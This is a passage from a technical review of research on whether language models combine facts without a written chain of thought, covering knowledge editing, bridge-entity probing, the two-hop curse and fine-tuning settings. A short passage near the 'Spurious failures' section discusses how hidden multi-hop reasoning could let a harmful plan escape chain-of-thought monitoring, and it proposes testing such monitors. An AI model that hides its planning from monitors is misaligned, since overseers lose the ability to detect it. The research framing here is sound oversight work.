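If a model combines facts when it answers, changing one of them should change its answer. Suppose an experimenter edits a model so that it gives Elton John as the performer of "Imagine", then asks who the performer's spouse is. A model that looks up the performer should now answer "David Furnish". One that has stored the answer, or links the song directly to Yoko Ono, should still answer "Yoko Ono".

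The evidence so far suggests that editing a single fact often doesn't update combined facts that depend on it. Yang and colleagues explain that if a model has stored a combined fact separately, the edit will leave it untouched. They cite a 2024 study by Ju and colleagues, which found that such shortcuts are more common when the first and last items often occur together in text, and that they can make multi-hop edits fail.

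However, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model stored it. The edit may have changed how the model completes "The performer of Imagine is" without changing what it retrieves in the middle of a longer question. A model may also hold several copies of the same fact, as Balesni and colleagues point out, and the edit may have changed only one.

A changed answer is more convincing, but the experimenter still needs the usual control for whether training has made the new answer more common in general. Here the control is to ask who the performers of other songs are married to, since those answers should stay the same. The experimenter should also check that the model still names Ono as Lennon's wife, because some editing methods damage other knowledge.

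### Looking for the bridge entity

A model that infers the answer by first identifying Lennon should represent him internally. Biran and colleagues looked for this representation in six models with 7 to 70 billion weights, using a method called Patchscopes. They took the model's hidden state at the word "Imagine" and inserted it into a different prompt, at a placeholder that followed short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. If the model then described John Lennon, they concluded that the hidden state had encoded him.

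When the models answered correctly, this method found the bridge entity in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. In LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared around layer 9 on average, and the final answer appeared around layer 16, at the last word of the question. This order is consistent with the model first working out who performed the song and then looking up his wife.

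But the method also found the bridge in 41% to 78% of cases where the models knew both facts and still gave the wrong answer. So a model can represent Lennon but fail to use that representation to answer the question. The model's layers also process the new prompt, so they may do some of the recall after the researchers move the hidden state.

Failure to find a bridge is also hard to interpret. Khandelwal and Pavlick used a related method, the logit lens, which treats a hidden state from a middle layer as if it were the final output. In Llama 3 3B, they found a clear trace of the intermediate word when the model turned a word into the Spanish for its opposite. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. The model may have gone directly from the film to the year, or it may have represented the director in a form that the logit lens can't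 read.

Biran and colleagues suggest that models sometimes fail because they identify the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the second fact. To test this, they took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the model continue. For between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the word whose hidden state they moved, at least one choice of layers led to the correct answer.

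Counting a failure as fixable if at least one pair of layers gives the right answer is a generous standard. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, 39% of the failures would seem fixable. The real attempts aren't independent, so luck probably explains less than this. A useful control would count how often the same procedure produces one particular wrong answer, such as another singer's wife. The researchers say the procedure isn't a practical way to improve a model, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

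### Replacing the bridge entity

Replacing the bridge, the intermediate concept that links the question to the answer, tests whether the model uses it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They identified features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

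This is good evidence that the model can get from a state to its capital. If it had only memorised the answer "Austin" to the Dallas question, we would not expect replacing Texas with California to make it say "Sacramento". *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to small models trained from scratch, with a control for answers that a model has already prepared.

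The swap doesn't show how much the original answer depended on Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so it may have answered "Austin" partly because Dallas and Austin often appear together. To measure how much each route contributes, an experimenter can suppress only the Texas features and see how likely "Austin" remains. If its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the model relied mostly on the two-step route, but if it falls only to 0.8, the shortcut is nearly enough to produce the answer.

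The researchers say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. They identify features with a second, more interpretable model that only approximates the original, so they test their conclusions by intervening in the original. Their result shows that a model can reason this way in at least one case, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

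### Greenblatt's multi-hop questions

Another approach is to write questions that almost nobody would have asked before. For example, Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, and Roger Martin du Gard won the prize in 1937. Text that connects him with rubidium must be extremely rare.

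To guard against lucky or memorised answers, Greenblatt chose templates with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and did the same for the intermediate steps. He also avoided steps that a model could treat as a single familiar phrase. For example, "the 17th US president" is so closely tied to Andrew Johnson that asking for that president's birthday is almost a one-hop question. He also checked that Claude Opus 4.5 could answer 99.7% of the single steps and, with reasoning allowed, 96.8% of the full questions.

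| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with a count to 300 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with a count to 300 | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. This also makes hidden reasoning a less likely explanation for Gemini's scores, since a model writing out hidden steps should have done better on four-hop questions. Greenblatt limited replies to 20 tokens as a further safeguard, and puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated Gemini's results at a bit under 10%.

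The question asking for the motto of the 35th state to join the union is more open to recall than the one about rubidium. Any encyclopedia article about West Virginia is likely to include both its motto and the fact that it was the 35th state, so the question would probably fail Yang's filter. Reporting scores separately for each template would show whether questions are easier when their facts often appear together.

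Newer models may score higher because they are better at combining facts, because they know more of them, or both. Without a one-hop score for every model, it is hard to say how much of GPT-4's low score comes from facts it didn't know.

Two of Greenblatt's other tests suggest that recalling facts in sequence is the difficult part. Models were better at adding up several recalled numbers than at answering questions where each fact depends on the one before. When the prompt included a table for every step and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. This fits Biran's explanation that the model has to find the first fact early enough to look up the second.

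Greenblatt also tested a public prediction from January 2023, when Leo Gao doubted that models would soon be able to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without a chain of thought. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both did so in all 128 attempts. The question had been public for years, so its answer could have been in their training text. But Greenblatt also wrote a set of similar questions, and Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of them correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. Memorising one public question can't explain those scores.

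A harder question from Gao asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini answered it correctly 80% of the time, but its accuracy on similar new questions was only 36.0%. Greenblatt suggests that the model was lucky or that Gao's question is easier than most. The model may also have seen the question before, and an experimenter can't tell which explanation is right from a single public question.

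### Inference during training

A model can also draw a conclusion during training, store it, and recall it when asked. Evans says that some inductive reasoning may happen like this, as the model finds a compact way to represent its data. City 50337 is a likely example. Training probably led the model gradually to treat the city as Paris, so that it doesn't work through thousands of distances each time someone asks about the city.

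Recalling a conclusion that the model inferred and stored earlier differs from repeating one that appeared in the training text. An experimenter can't search that text to find out when the model made the inference. The timing matters when removing knowledge from a model, because a stored conclusion may remain after the facts behind it are removed.

The order in which a model learns the facts offers one way to test this. Suppose a model trained on the invented couples does answer "Showing" when asked where Russ's spouse was born. An experimenter could train two copies of the original model:

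1. Copy A first learns that Hay was born in Showing, and then that Russ is married to Hay.
2. Copy B first learns that Russ is married to Hay, and then that Hay was born in Showing.

Copy A has already learned Hay's birthplace when it trains on the marriage, so it could link Russ to Showing at that point. Copy B learns the birthplace only later, from documents that never mention Russ, and because of the reversal curse it is unlikely to recall him from Hay's name. If only copy A answers the two-hop question correctly, the inference probably happened during training. If both copies do equally well, they are more likely to be combining the facts when they answer.

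Training on one fact can make a model forget another, so the experimenter should score only the couples for whom both copies still recall both facts. Mixing the earlier facts back into the second stage would prevent forgetting, but it would spoil the design by giving copy B another chance to link Russ to Showing.

A second test is to change one of the facts after training. The experimenter trains copy A further on documents stating that Hay was born in Marble, without mentioning Russ, and confirms that it now gives Marble as her birthplace. If it still gives Showing as the birthplace of Russ's spouse, it may have stored the old conclusion, or the new fact may not have reached the part of the model that answers two-hop questions. If it gives Marble, it is almost certainly combining the facts when it answers. The model may combine facts for only some couples, so the experimenter should test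 all of them and report the share of answers that changed.

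## What did the two-hop experiments with invented facts show?

Balesni and colleagues found that their models failed completely at the two-hop question when both facts were invented. They published this result in 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse: LLMs trained on A→B, B→C fail to learn A→C*. The current version, from 2025, has a milder title, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, and its abstract describes language models as "undeniably capable" of two-hop reasoning without a chain of thought. The paper still reports the complete failure, but it also reports settings in which the models partly succeed.

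### Two invented facts

The main experiment used 693 couples, with a birth city for each spouse. For 450 couples, which served as auxiliary demonstrations, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with the reasoning written out and once with only the city. For the other 243 couples, the models trained only on the two single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 wordings of each question and answer, the training data contained 68,580 question–answer pairs.

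All four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) learned the single facts and answered the test questions well with a chain of thought. GPT-4o did worse at this than GPT-4o mini, and the researchers suspect this is related to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Without a chain of thought, every model performed at chance. If each couple has its own city, guessing would give about one correct answer in 243, and a model that combined the facts for only 5% of the couples would get about 12 right, so the test could have detected even a weak ability.

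The demonstrations may not have taught the model to combine facts as the researchers hoped. It could learn the direct answers for the 450 couples either by going through each spouse or by memorising one city per person, and both lower the training loss equally. Training Llama without the written-out reasoning, or on the single facts alone, made its chain-of-thought answers much worse and left its direct answers at chance.

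### Two attempts to repair the failure

One possible cause is the order in which the layers store the facts. If fine-tuning put the birthplace in an earlier layer than the marriage, the model would identify Hay too late to look up the birthplace. Biran's group suspected the same cause for failures on real facts. But the researchers point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because facts scattered at random across the layers would be in the right order half the time, and accuracy would be around 50%.

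They tested the idea anyway on Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. They trained layers 0 to 12 on the marriages while freezing the others, then layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, then all the layers on the two-hop questions. They ran the whole sequence twice to limit forgetting. The test loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

Freezing layers controls where the model stores a fact, but not what triggers its recall. The middle layers learned to produce "Showing" when the text contained the word "Hay". The two-hop question contains the phrase "Russ's spouse" instead, so the middle layers will produce "Showing" only if what the early layers compute from that phrase is similar enough to what they compute from "Hay".

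For the other repair, the researchers tried to create this resemblance by adding a second loss at layer 10, on the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. One version pushed the hidden state towards predicting "Hay" as output, and the other pushed it towards the vector that stands for "Hay" as an input word. Neither raised direct accuracy.

The added loss reached zero on the training questions but not on the test questions. For the version that predicts the name, the researchers describe a test loss of 10 as close to chance. A model that had learned only the list of 693 spouses and guessed among them would have a loss of ln 693, about 6.5. The models had apparently memorised the right internal state for each training question without learning a general way to get from a phrase like "Russ's spouse" to Hay. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that did find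 Hay would have answered correctly.

### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Llama began to answer some two-hop questions directly when the marriage and the birthplace were in the same training document. The most obvious possible explanation is that it learned a direct association between "Russ" and the birthplace, "Showing", which it can do only if it is trained to predict "Showing" with "Russ" in its context.

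The researchers always put the marriage first, to avoid the reversal curse. Reversing the order would be a good test of the direct-association explanation. In "Hay was born in Showing. Russ is married to Hay", each sentence still states its fact in the useful direction, so a model that goes through Hay should do about as well as before. A model that relies on a link from Russ to Showing should drop to chance, because "Russ" now comes after the city.

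Accuracy fell when facts about three other couples separated the two sentences. In the comments on Balesni and colleagues' post about the paper, a reader argued that even the remaining successes might be simple association between names and cities, and proposed comparing the score with that of a model that picks any city from the right document. One of the team agreed, wished they had done this, and conceded that success with shared documents "probably doesn't count as true reasoning".

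The reader then reran the experiment with three other couples in each document. One seed scored about 25%, compared with roughly 5% in the paper, and the reader took this as a sign of real two-hop reasoning. But each document contained four cities, so a model that recalled the right document and picked a city at random would also score 25%. The paper's 5% is no better evidence, since a model could reach it by recalling the right document one time in five and then guessing.

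This baseline is fair only if the same four couples appear together in every wording. If the other couples change from one wording to the next, Showing is the only city that always appears with Russ, and counting co-occurrences is enough to find it. The order of the cities should also vary, because in the paper's example the second person in the list of marriages has the second city in the list of birthplaces.

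In the other half of this experiment, the researchers did no fine-tuning. They put the facts about the target couple and ten others in the prompt, in random order, and asked for a direct answer. Llama's accuracy was above zero, but the relevant baseline is 9%, the score for naming a random city from the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tend to guess at random when a prompt contains distracting premises. A three-layer model that they trained on the same kind of task also guessed at random for a long time, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy. Some of the difficulty may therefore be unrelated to stored facts.

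### An invented fact and a real one

The result that fits the old title least well comes from an experiment in which only one of the two facts needed for each answer was invented. The researchers made 17 small datasets of about 20 facts each, linking fictional people to real things, such as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to the programming language Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one dataset at a time, then asked questions that combined an invented fact with one the model already knew, such as who created Nadia's favourite programming language (Martin Odersky).

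Balesni's group adapted this semi-synthetic design from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025), which proposes that models acquire during pretraining the mechanisms they later use to draw conclusions from new facts. The group considered that experiment well controlled but cautioned that it covered only one type of entity, such as linking a person to a city. Their own 17 datasets produced 63 types of question.

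Llama recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly. If it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, it would have answered about 64% (0.99 × 0.65), more than three times as many.

Guessing probably accounts for some of the 20%. The scoring allowed the model to produce only valid answers, and with about 20 people per dataset, a random answer is right about 5% of the time, or more often if several people share an answer. Let p be the share of questions that the model answers by combining facts, and suppose it guesses on the rest. Then

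p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.20,

which gives p ≈ 0.16, or about a quarter of the ceiling. The average also hides large differences between categories of question, as in the tests on real facts. In the discussion of the post, one of the team described latent two-hop reasoning as unreliable and wrote that they hadn't meant to suggest that it "just works".

The 64% ceiling assumes that a model can build on any fact it can recall, so it may be too high. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences after fine-tuning, from "inert" ones, which the model can recite but not use in the task at hand. Recall was a worse predictor of whether a fact would be active than how easily a linear formula could read the fact from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning. The study tested a looser kind of inference, from one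 city to another that resembles it in some respect, so its relevance to two-hop questions is plausible but not established.

Balesni's group concluded that models can compose two facts "as long as one of the facts is naturally acquired". This is broader than what they tested, because the real fact always came second. They didn't try a real first fact with an invented second one, such as teaching the model an invented favourite drink for Odersky and then asking for the favourite drink of Scala's creator. When asked about this, a member of the group pointed to an experiment of this kind in Feng's paper.

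### Practice as a second step

Experiments on small models trained from scratch suggest why the real fact helped. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on random facts about abstract entities. They taught it every single fact, but included only some of those facts in the two-hop questions used for training. They then tested it on new two-hop questions:

| First fact used in two-hop training questions? | Second fact used in them? | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
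|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Eventually perfect |
| No | Yes | Rose noticeably, but later |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The invented couples in Balesni's test belong in the last row, because neither the marriage nor the birthplace had ever appeared in a two-hop question, and accuracy on them was also at chance. Nadia's case looks more like the second row. Her preference for Scala appeared in training only as a single fact, but the model's pretraining text probably used facts about Scala indirectly, as in a remark that the developers of the data-processing software Spark chose a language created by Odersky.

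Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the upper layers learn. In their model, the lower five layers identify the bridge entity. When the model trains on a single fact, such as Hay's birthplace, those layers have already found the answer, and the upper layers only need to convert it into a word. The upper layers never learn to start from Hay and find Showing, as the two-hop question requires. To test this, the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on single facts, with hidden states as input instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, even though this training contained no two-hop questions. Running the same layers twice in each forward pass also solved the problem.

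The match with Balesni's results is suggestive, but the small model had no pretraining and its entities were bare symbols. Johnston and Belrose (2025) also reached a different conclusion about the first fact. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, they tested how many facts models of different sizes can learn, starting from an estimate that a model can store about 2 bits per weight. A fact that picks one person out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so a model with a million weights could store about 200,000 such facts. If it has to store each fact twice, once for use as a first step and once as a second, it could store only about 100,000.

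Their results matched the second figure when models answered two-hop questions directly, but models that wrote a chain of thought didn't need the extra copy. Someone from that project commented on the post that a model could combine the two facts only after seeing both the marriage as the first step of some two-hop question and the birthplace as the second step of another. In Zhang's experiment, practice with the second fact was enough, and Nadia's preference for Scala was also never practised as a first step. The commenter noticed this discrepancy with Balesni's result and concluded that real facts must differ from invented ones in some further way.

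Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how the model represents the bridge entity. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns where she was born, it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. Nothing in training makes these two representations of Hay alike. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) supports this. In synthetic settings, adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, in effect "Hay is Hay", let models combine facts that they otherwise couldn't. These examples contain no information about couples or cities, so they can't leak the answer.

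### A rerun in 2026

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, repeated the semi-synthetic experiment with a slightly different number of datasets (18) and 1,380 two-hop questions. Ordinary fine-tuning and the two added losses Balesni's group had tried all gave about the same results as before. A new loss more than doubled the score.

| Training method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
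| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| Pushing the bridge towards its input vector | 17% | 11% |
| Pushing the bridge towards predicting its name | 22% | 20% |
| Shi's loss | 49% | 41% |
| Ceiling (question names the real entity) | 67% | 66% |

Shi's explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the new fact near the end of the forward pass, while the second hop needs the entity in the middle layers. The evidence comes mostly from a test in which Shi fine-tuned the model on altered facts about real people, such as their citizenship, and then asked for the head of state of their country. The model could name the new country, but in most cases its middle-layer hidden state at "the country of citizenship of" that person was still closer to the old one.

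Shi then replaced that hidden state with the one the original model has when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. On Qwen, this raised accuracy to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on the training method. Inserting the hidden state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20% on any model. The second step therefore worked once the model had the right input.

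The new loss trains the model towards the same state, using short descriptions of the bridge and no two-hop questions. With everything else held constant, Shi also tried training the model to predict the entity's name or to match its input vector, and neither worked. This suggests that Balesni's group had a sound idea but the wrong target. The ordinary model answered only 51% to 55% of the equivalent questions about its own unedited facts, so falling short of the product of the two recall rates is normal even for facts from pretraining.

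Shi's result comes from a single preprint, and all three of its benchmarks use a real entity as the bridge. The new loss needs a target, and the original model's rich internal state for Japan or Scala can provide one. For "Hay", the model has only the ordinary meaning, dried grass, and no state for a woman of that name who was born in Showing. The result can explain much of the gap between 20% and 64%, but it may not hold when both facts are invented.

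### What causes the failure?

The two-hop curse is too strong as a claim about what models can do. Llama 3 8B combined some invented facts with real ones, and the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku and OLMo 7B found two-step inference over real facts. The results still support a weaker claim, that models combine facts unreliably and need some extra storage to do it. It is uncertain how far this applies to current models, since the largest model that Balesni's group fine-tuned was GPT-4o, from 2024, and Shi's largest had 14 billion weights.

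Another possibility is that the limit is specific to fine-tuned facts. Shi's results fit this well, but fine-tuning can't be the only cause, because models trained from scratch failed in the same way. Balesni's group also noted that if fine-tuning stores facts in an unusable form, it is surprising that models could combine a fine-tuned fact with a real one at all.

The mixture of training data probably explains more of the results than any other factor. It accounts for the failure with two invented facts, the partial success with one, and the failures in models that had no fine-tuning. It is also consistent with Balesni's results, where direct answers stayed at chance in all three data mixtures, because none of those mixtures used the facts about the test couples in two-hop questions, which was the practice that Zhang's models needed. Each bridge entity also appeared in only two single facts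 and at most one two-hop fact, and the researchers acknowledge that this fixed ratio may not have pushed the models enough to learn the inference.

A reader of the post suggested that a model forms a proper concept of Hay only when many facts connect to her. The reader later tried this informally with sets of matched items, such as a country, a colour and an animal, training models on some of the links between items and testing them on others. With six items per set, a Pythia model learned to match all of them after seeing 12 of the 30 possible directed links, but Gemma 3 1B, trained with LoRA, did not.

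An experimenter could test the data-mixture explanation on the invented couples by making Hay the boss of another person, Bob. The training set would include the question of where Bob's boss was born, with the direct answer "Showing", and the test would still ask where Russ's spouse was born. No training document would connect Russ with Showing, so the model still couldn't answer by associating the two directly. If the model now answers correctly, it only needed training on the birthplace as a second step. If it fails until the training data also asks something else about Russ's spouse, such as her favourite food, Johnston and Belrose's stricter condition is right. If it fails even then, the explanation based on fine-tuning becomes more likely.

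### Spurious failures

Balesni and colleagues warn that experiments can produce spurious failures as well as the spurious successes that come from using real facts. A researcher who tests only invented facts may conclude that models can't combine facts silently, when the real problem is the artificial dataset. Balesni and colleagues say their own main experiment would be misleading if considered alone.

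The semi-synthetic result means that people who oversee models by reading their chain of thought can't assume that a harmful plan built from separately learned facts would have to appear there. Spurious failures are the more dangerous error for them because they make that assumption look safe.

The researchers therefore recommend testing oversight directly, by having agents attempt harmful tasks while another model monitors their written reasoning. One reader of the post thought this undervalued simple experiments, because the reversal curse had been a useful surprise about how models differ from people. A team member agreed that they might have "over-updated a bit" when the similar result they expected turned out to be messier.

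## How much do results change with training settings and random seeds?

Badly chosen training settings or an unlucky seed can also cause a spurious failure. An experimenter who reports one run can't tell how much the score depends on the settings and seed.

### Learning rate, batch size and epochs

Training changes the weights once per batch, so the number of updates is

updates = documents × epochs / batch size.

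The reversal experiments trained on 3,600 documents for ten epochs, which takes 36,000 updates at a batch size of 1 and 2,250 at a batch size of 16. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a crude measure of how much training a model receives.

Berglund and colleagues tried 20 settings on the smallest GPT-3 model, combining five batch sizes from 1 to 16 with four learning rates. By a rough measure, the strongest setting gave 128 times as much training as the weakest. They also tried 12 settings on Llama-7B, which covered a 320-fold range. Accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero in every setting, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to be the cause of the reversal curse.

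The evidence is slightly weaker than the number of settings suggests. If a setting were too weak to teach a model the facts in their trained order, the model would also score zero on reversals, whatever it was capable of. The researchers plot accuracy in both directions at every setting for GPT-3 but only in the reverse direction for Llama-7B, so readers can't tell which of Llama-7B's 12 zeros come from settings that taught it the facts.

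When Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on identical copies of the chatbot descriptions, it scored higher after one epoch than after five. Both scores were so low that this is weak evidence that extra epochs reduce performance.

In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) fine-tuned commercial models on questions and answers about new facts for up to 30 epochs and found that more epochs helped. OpenAI's models could repeat the training answers after 10 to 20 epochs, but their scores on reworded questions kept improving up to 30.

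The two results are easier to reconcile if we count how often a model saw each fact. The chatbot models saw 300 copies of each description in one epoch, while Wu's models saw each FineTuneBench question and answer only 30 times in 30 epochs. Papers should report exposures per fact as well as epochs.

In the chatbot study, the LLaMA models trained with a total batch size of 512 or 1,024, depending on how many graphics processors a run used, while GPT-3 trained with a batch size of 8. The training set had about 3,150 documents. If each counted as one example, an epoch was about six or three updates for LLaMA and nearly 400 for GPT-3. Comparing the two families therefore mixes a difference between models with a large difference in training. The researchers also picked the GPT-3 settings on an earlier, simpler version of the task and didn't tune them again, so the chatbot scores may understate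 what the GPT-3 models could do.

### Which words count toward the loss

A model isn't directly trained to produce words that the loss leaves out, which is why Mayne and the reversal team argued over masked prompts. In the chatbot study, the team avoided the issue by putting each entire document in the completion. This is harder with chat models, because their training data has to look like a conversation. In the small 2023 follow-up, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with each description in the assistant's reply to "Tell me a fact", because they guessed that the fine-tuning service gave those words more weight.

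Wu and colleagues compared four formats for training OpenAI's models on news stories: questions with answers, sentences with the answer blanked out, and whole sentences as the assistant's reply, with or without an instruction to learn the information. Questions with answers worked best, averaging 73% on reworded questions. Sentences with blanks came next, with 40% on the original questions and 25% on the reworded ones.

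The comparison favours the question-and-answer format because the test also used questions. It still shows that a model can seem not to have learned a fact from a plain statement when a different format would have taught it. An experimenter who needs plain statements, as in a test of reversal, has to check recall for that format instead of relying on results from another.

### Which weights change

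Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA uses fewer computing resources by training two thin matrices and adding their product to the original weight matrix. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, if the thin matrices are 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

It is hard to tell from the experiments so far whether this restriction affects out-of-context reasoning. In the informal test with sets of matched items, only the model trained with LoRA failed, but it was also a different model. A fair test would fine-tune the same model on the same facts with and without LoRA, after tuning the learning rate separately for each method.

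Prompt tuning trains vectors placed before the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When Berglund and colleagues tested it on the single fact about Daphne Barrington, they initialised these vectors with wordings of that fact. The model therefore began training with the fact readable in its context window, and models can usually reverse a fact in that position. After 50 epochs, the correct description still made her name no more likely than other descriptions did. Training may have moved the vectors away from readable text, or the model may have given the only name in its context whatever the question. Either way, the experiment tests something rather different from recall of a fact stored in the weights.

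Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, added new tokens to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and trained only the input embeddings of those tokens. For ten tokens in Llama 3 8B, that is about 41,000 parameters out of eight billion. They computed the loss only on the final "Yes" or "No". The training questions established an order, such as a < b and b < c, and the test asked about pairs left out of training, such as a and c.

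In the simplest version, every training answer about the order was "Yes", and Llama learned to say yes whatever the order. It scored 97% to 99% on whether a < c, but 1% when the two tokens were swapped. With a balanced training set, it scored 55% to 65% for tokens two to six steps apart and 76% to 90% for tokens further apart.

The researchers suggest that the models learned something like a fuzzy number line, where distant numbers are easier to compare. The widest gaps may have a simpler explanation. In an order of ten tokens, only the two end tokens are nine steps apart, and one always appears in training as the smaller and the other as the larger. A model could answer correctly by remembering that about each token, without chaining any comparisons.

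Because the other weights stay frozen, this method can succeed only by using abilities the model already had. A failure is harder to interpret, since a fact may need changes elsewhere in the model. Shaki and colleagues also argue that the reversal curse comes from the ambiguity of the word "is", because their models could learn that a = b implies b = a. Llama scored 62% to 75% on this, against a chance level of 50%, but Mistral scored 40% to 49% on the balanced version. More importantly, the question contained both tokens and asked for a yes or no. Models can often recognise a reversed fact in a list of options when they can't produce it, so this result doesn't show that wording causes the curse.

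### Commercial fine-tuning services

When a company runs the fine-tuning, the experimenter may not know which weights change. OpenAI's fine-tuning service let users set only the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, and didn't disclose whether it used LoRA. Wu and colleagues used the default learning rate and a batch size of 1 to teach five models six facts, such as age and favourite colour, about each of 25 invented people.

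| Model | Training questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% | 1% |

GPT-4o did much worse than GPT-4o mini, as it did in Balesni's two-hop experiment with a chain of thought. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models memorise new information more easily, but all three OpenAI models memorised their training answers well, and the gap appears only when the question changes. Alternatively, the default settings may have suited GPT-4o mini better. The researchers tried other learning rates and batch sizes on a small scale and found no improvement, but they don't say which models they tested.

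The Gemini models mostly replied that no such person was known, even after 30 epochs. An experimenter who could use only Google's service might have concluded that fine-tuning can't teach facts.

Some of the drop on reworded questions may come from the instructions before the question. For the news stories, the researchers reworded those instructions too. In their printed example for invented people, the "rephrased" question about Zihipel's weight is identical to the training question, yet GPT-4o answered 126 instead of 189. The example may be a misprint, but if it isn't, something other than the question's wording caused the wrong answer.

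FineTuneBench also included questions that require out-of-context inference, such as whether one invented person is heavier than another. None of the models clearly improved on them. GPT-4o mini's failure is evidence about inference because it recalled 89% of the facts, so it should be able to recall both weights for about 79% of the pairs. GPT-4o recalled only 19% of the facts, so we can't tell from its failure whether it can make the inference.

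Outsiders will soon be unable to repeat these experiments. OpenAI told developers on 7 May 2026 that access to its fine-tuning service would change, and an update to its *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) says it is winding the platform down and has closed it to new users. Existing customers can start training runs until 6 January 2027, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models. Anyone who wants to test whether GPT-4o's low score came from the default settings has only a few months left. After that, experimenters will have to rely mainly on open-weight models, where they can at least choose and report every setting.

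### Prompt formats and seeds

The layout of the test prompt can matter as much as the training. In the chatbot study, the largest GPT-3 scored between 19% and 42% on five formats after the same training. Two equally plain formats that differed only in how they introduced the chatbot and the input gave 37% and 29%. Accuracy rose with model size across all four sizes of GPT-3 in every format. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that accuracy improves with size than it is for any particular score.

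The 2023 follow-up had a similar spread, from 32% to 50%, so its experimenter recommended averaging over several formats. He also reported large differences between fine-tuning runs, so the fall from 40% to 32% when he added the formats to the training data could be partly noise. To check this, he would have needed several seeds with the formats in training and several without.

Differences between seeds can hide a pattern that appears in the average. Shaki and colleagues ran each experiment ten times with different random starting vectors. When they averaged the trained vectors over the ten runs and plotted them, the ordered tokens lay along a curve resembling the one for ordinary numbers. They couldn't see this pattern in any single run.

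They also gave the model the averaged vectors and tested it again. Overall, the scores differed little from the average of the ten separate runs, but some individual results changed a lot. Mistral recognised that a token equals itself 94% of the time on average over the runs, but 16% of the time with the averaged vectors. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, concludes that the models mostly beat chance but don't answer every query consistently.

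Some experiments use random seeds at two stages. In the reinforcement learning test with Pangolin, Berglund and colleagues averaged over 50 runs that started from only five fine-tuned models. If the five models differ, the 50 runs provide less evidence than 50 independent runs would. The effect was far too large for this to change the conclusion, but it would matter for a difference of a few points.

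### A standard error that includes the facts

The largest GPT-3 scored 50.0% ± 2.1 on name-first facts tested in the order they were trained. The 2.1 is a standard deviation over test prompts and seeds, all of which used the same 30 facts. To estimate how well the model would do on other facts of this kind, we also need to know how much the score would vary with a different set of facts.

If the model either knows a fact or doesn't, whatever the prompt and seed, the test amounts to 30 yes-or-no results. The standard error is then

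√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091,

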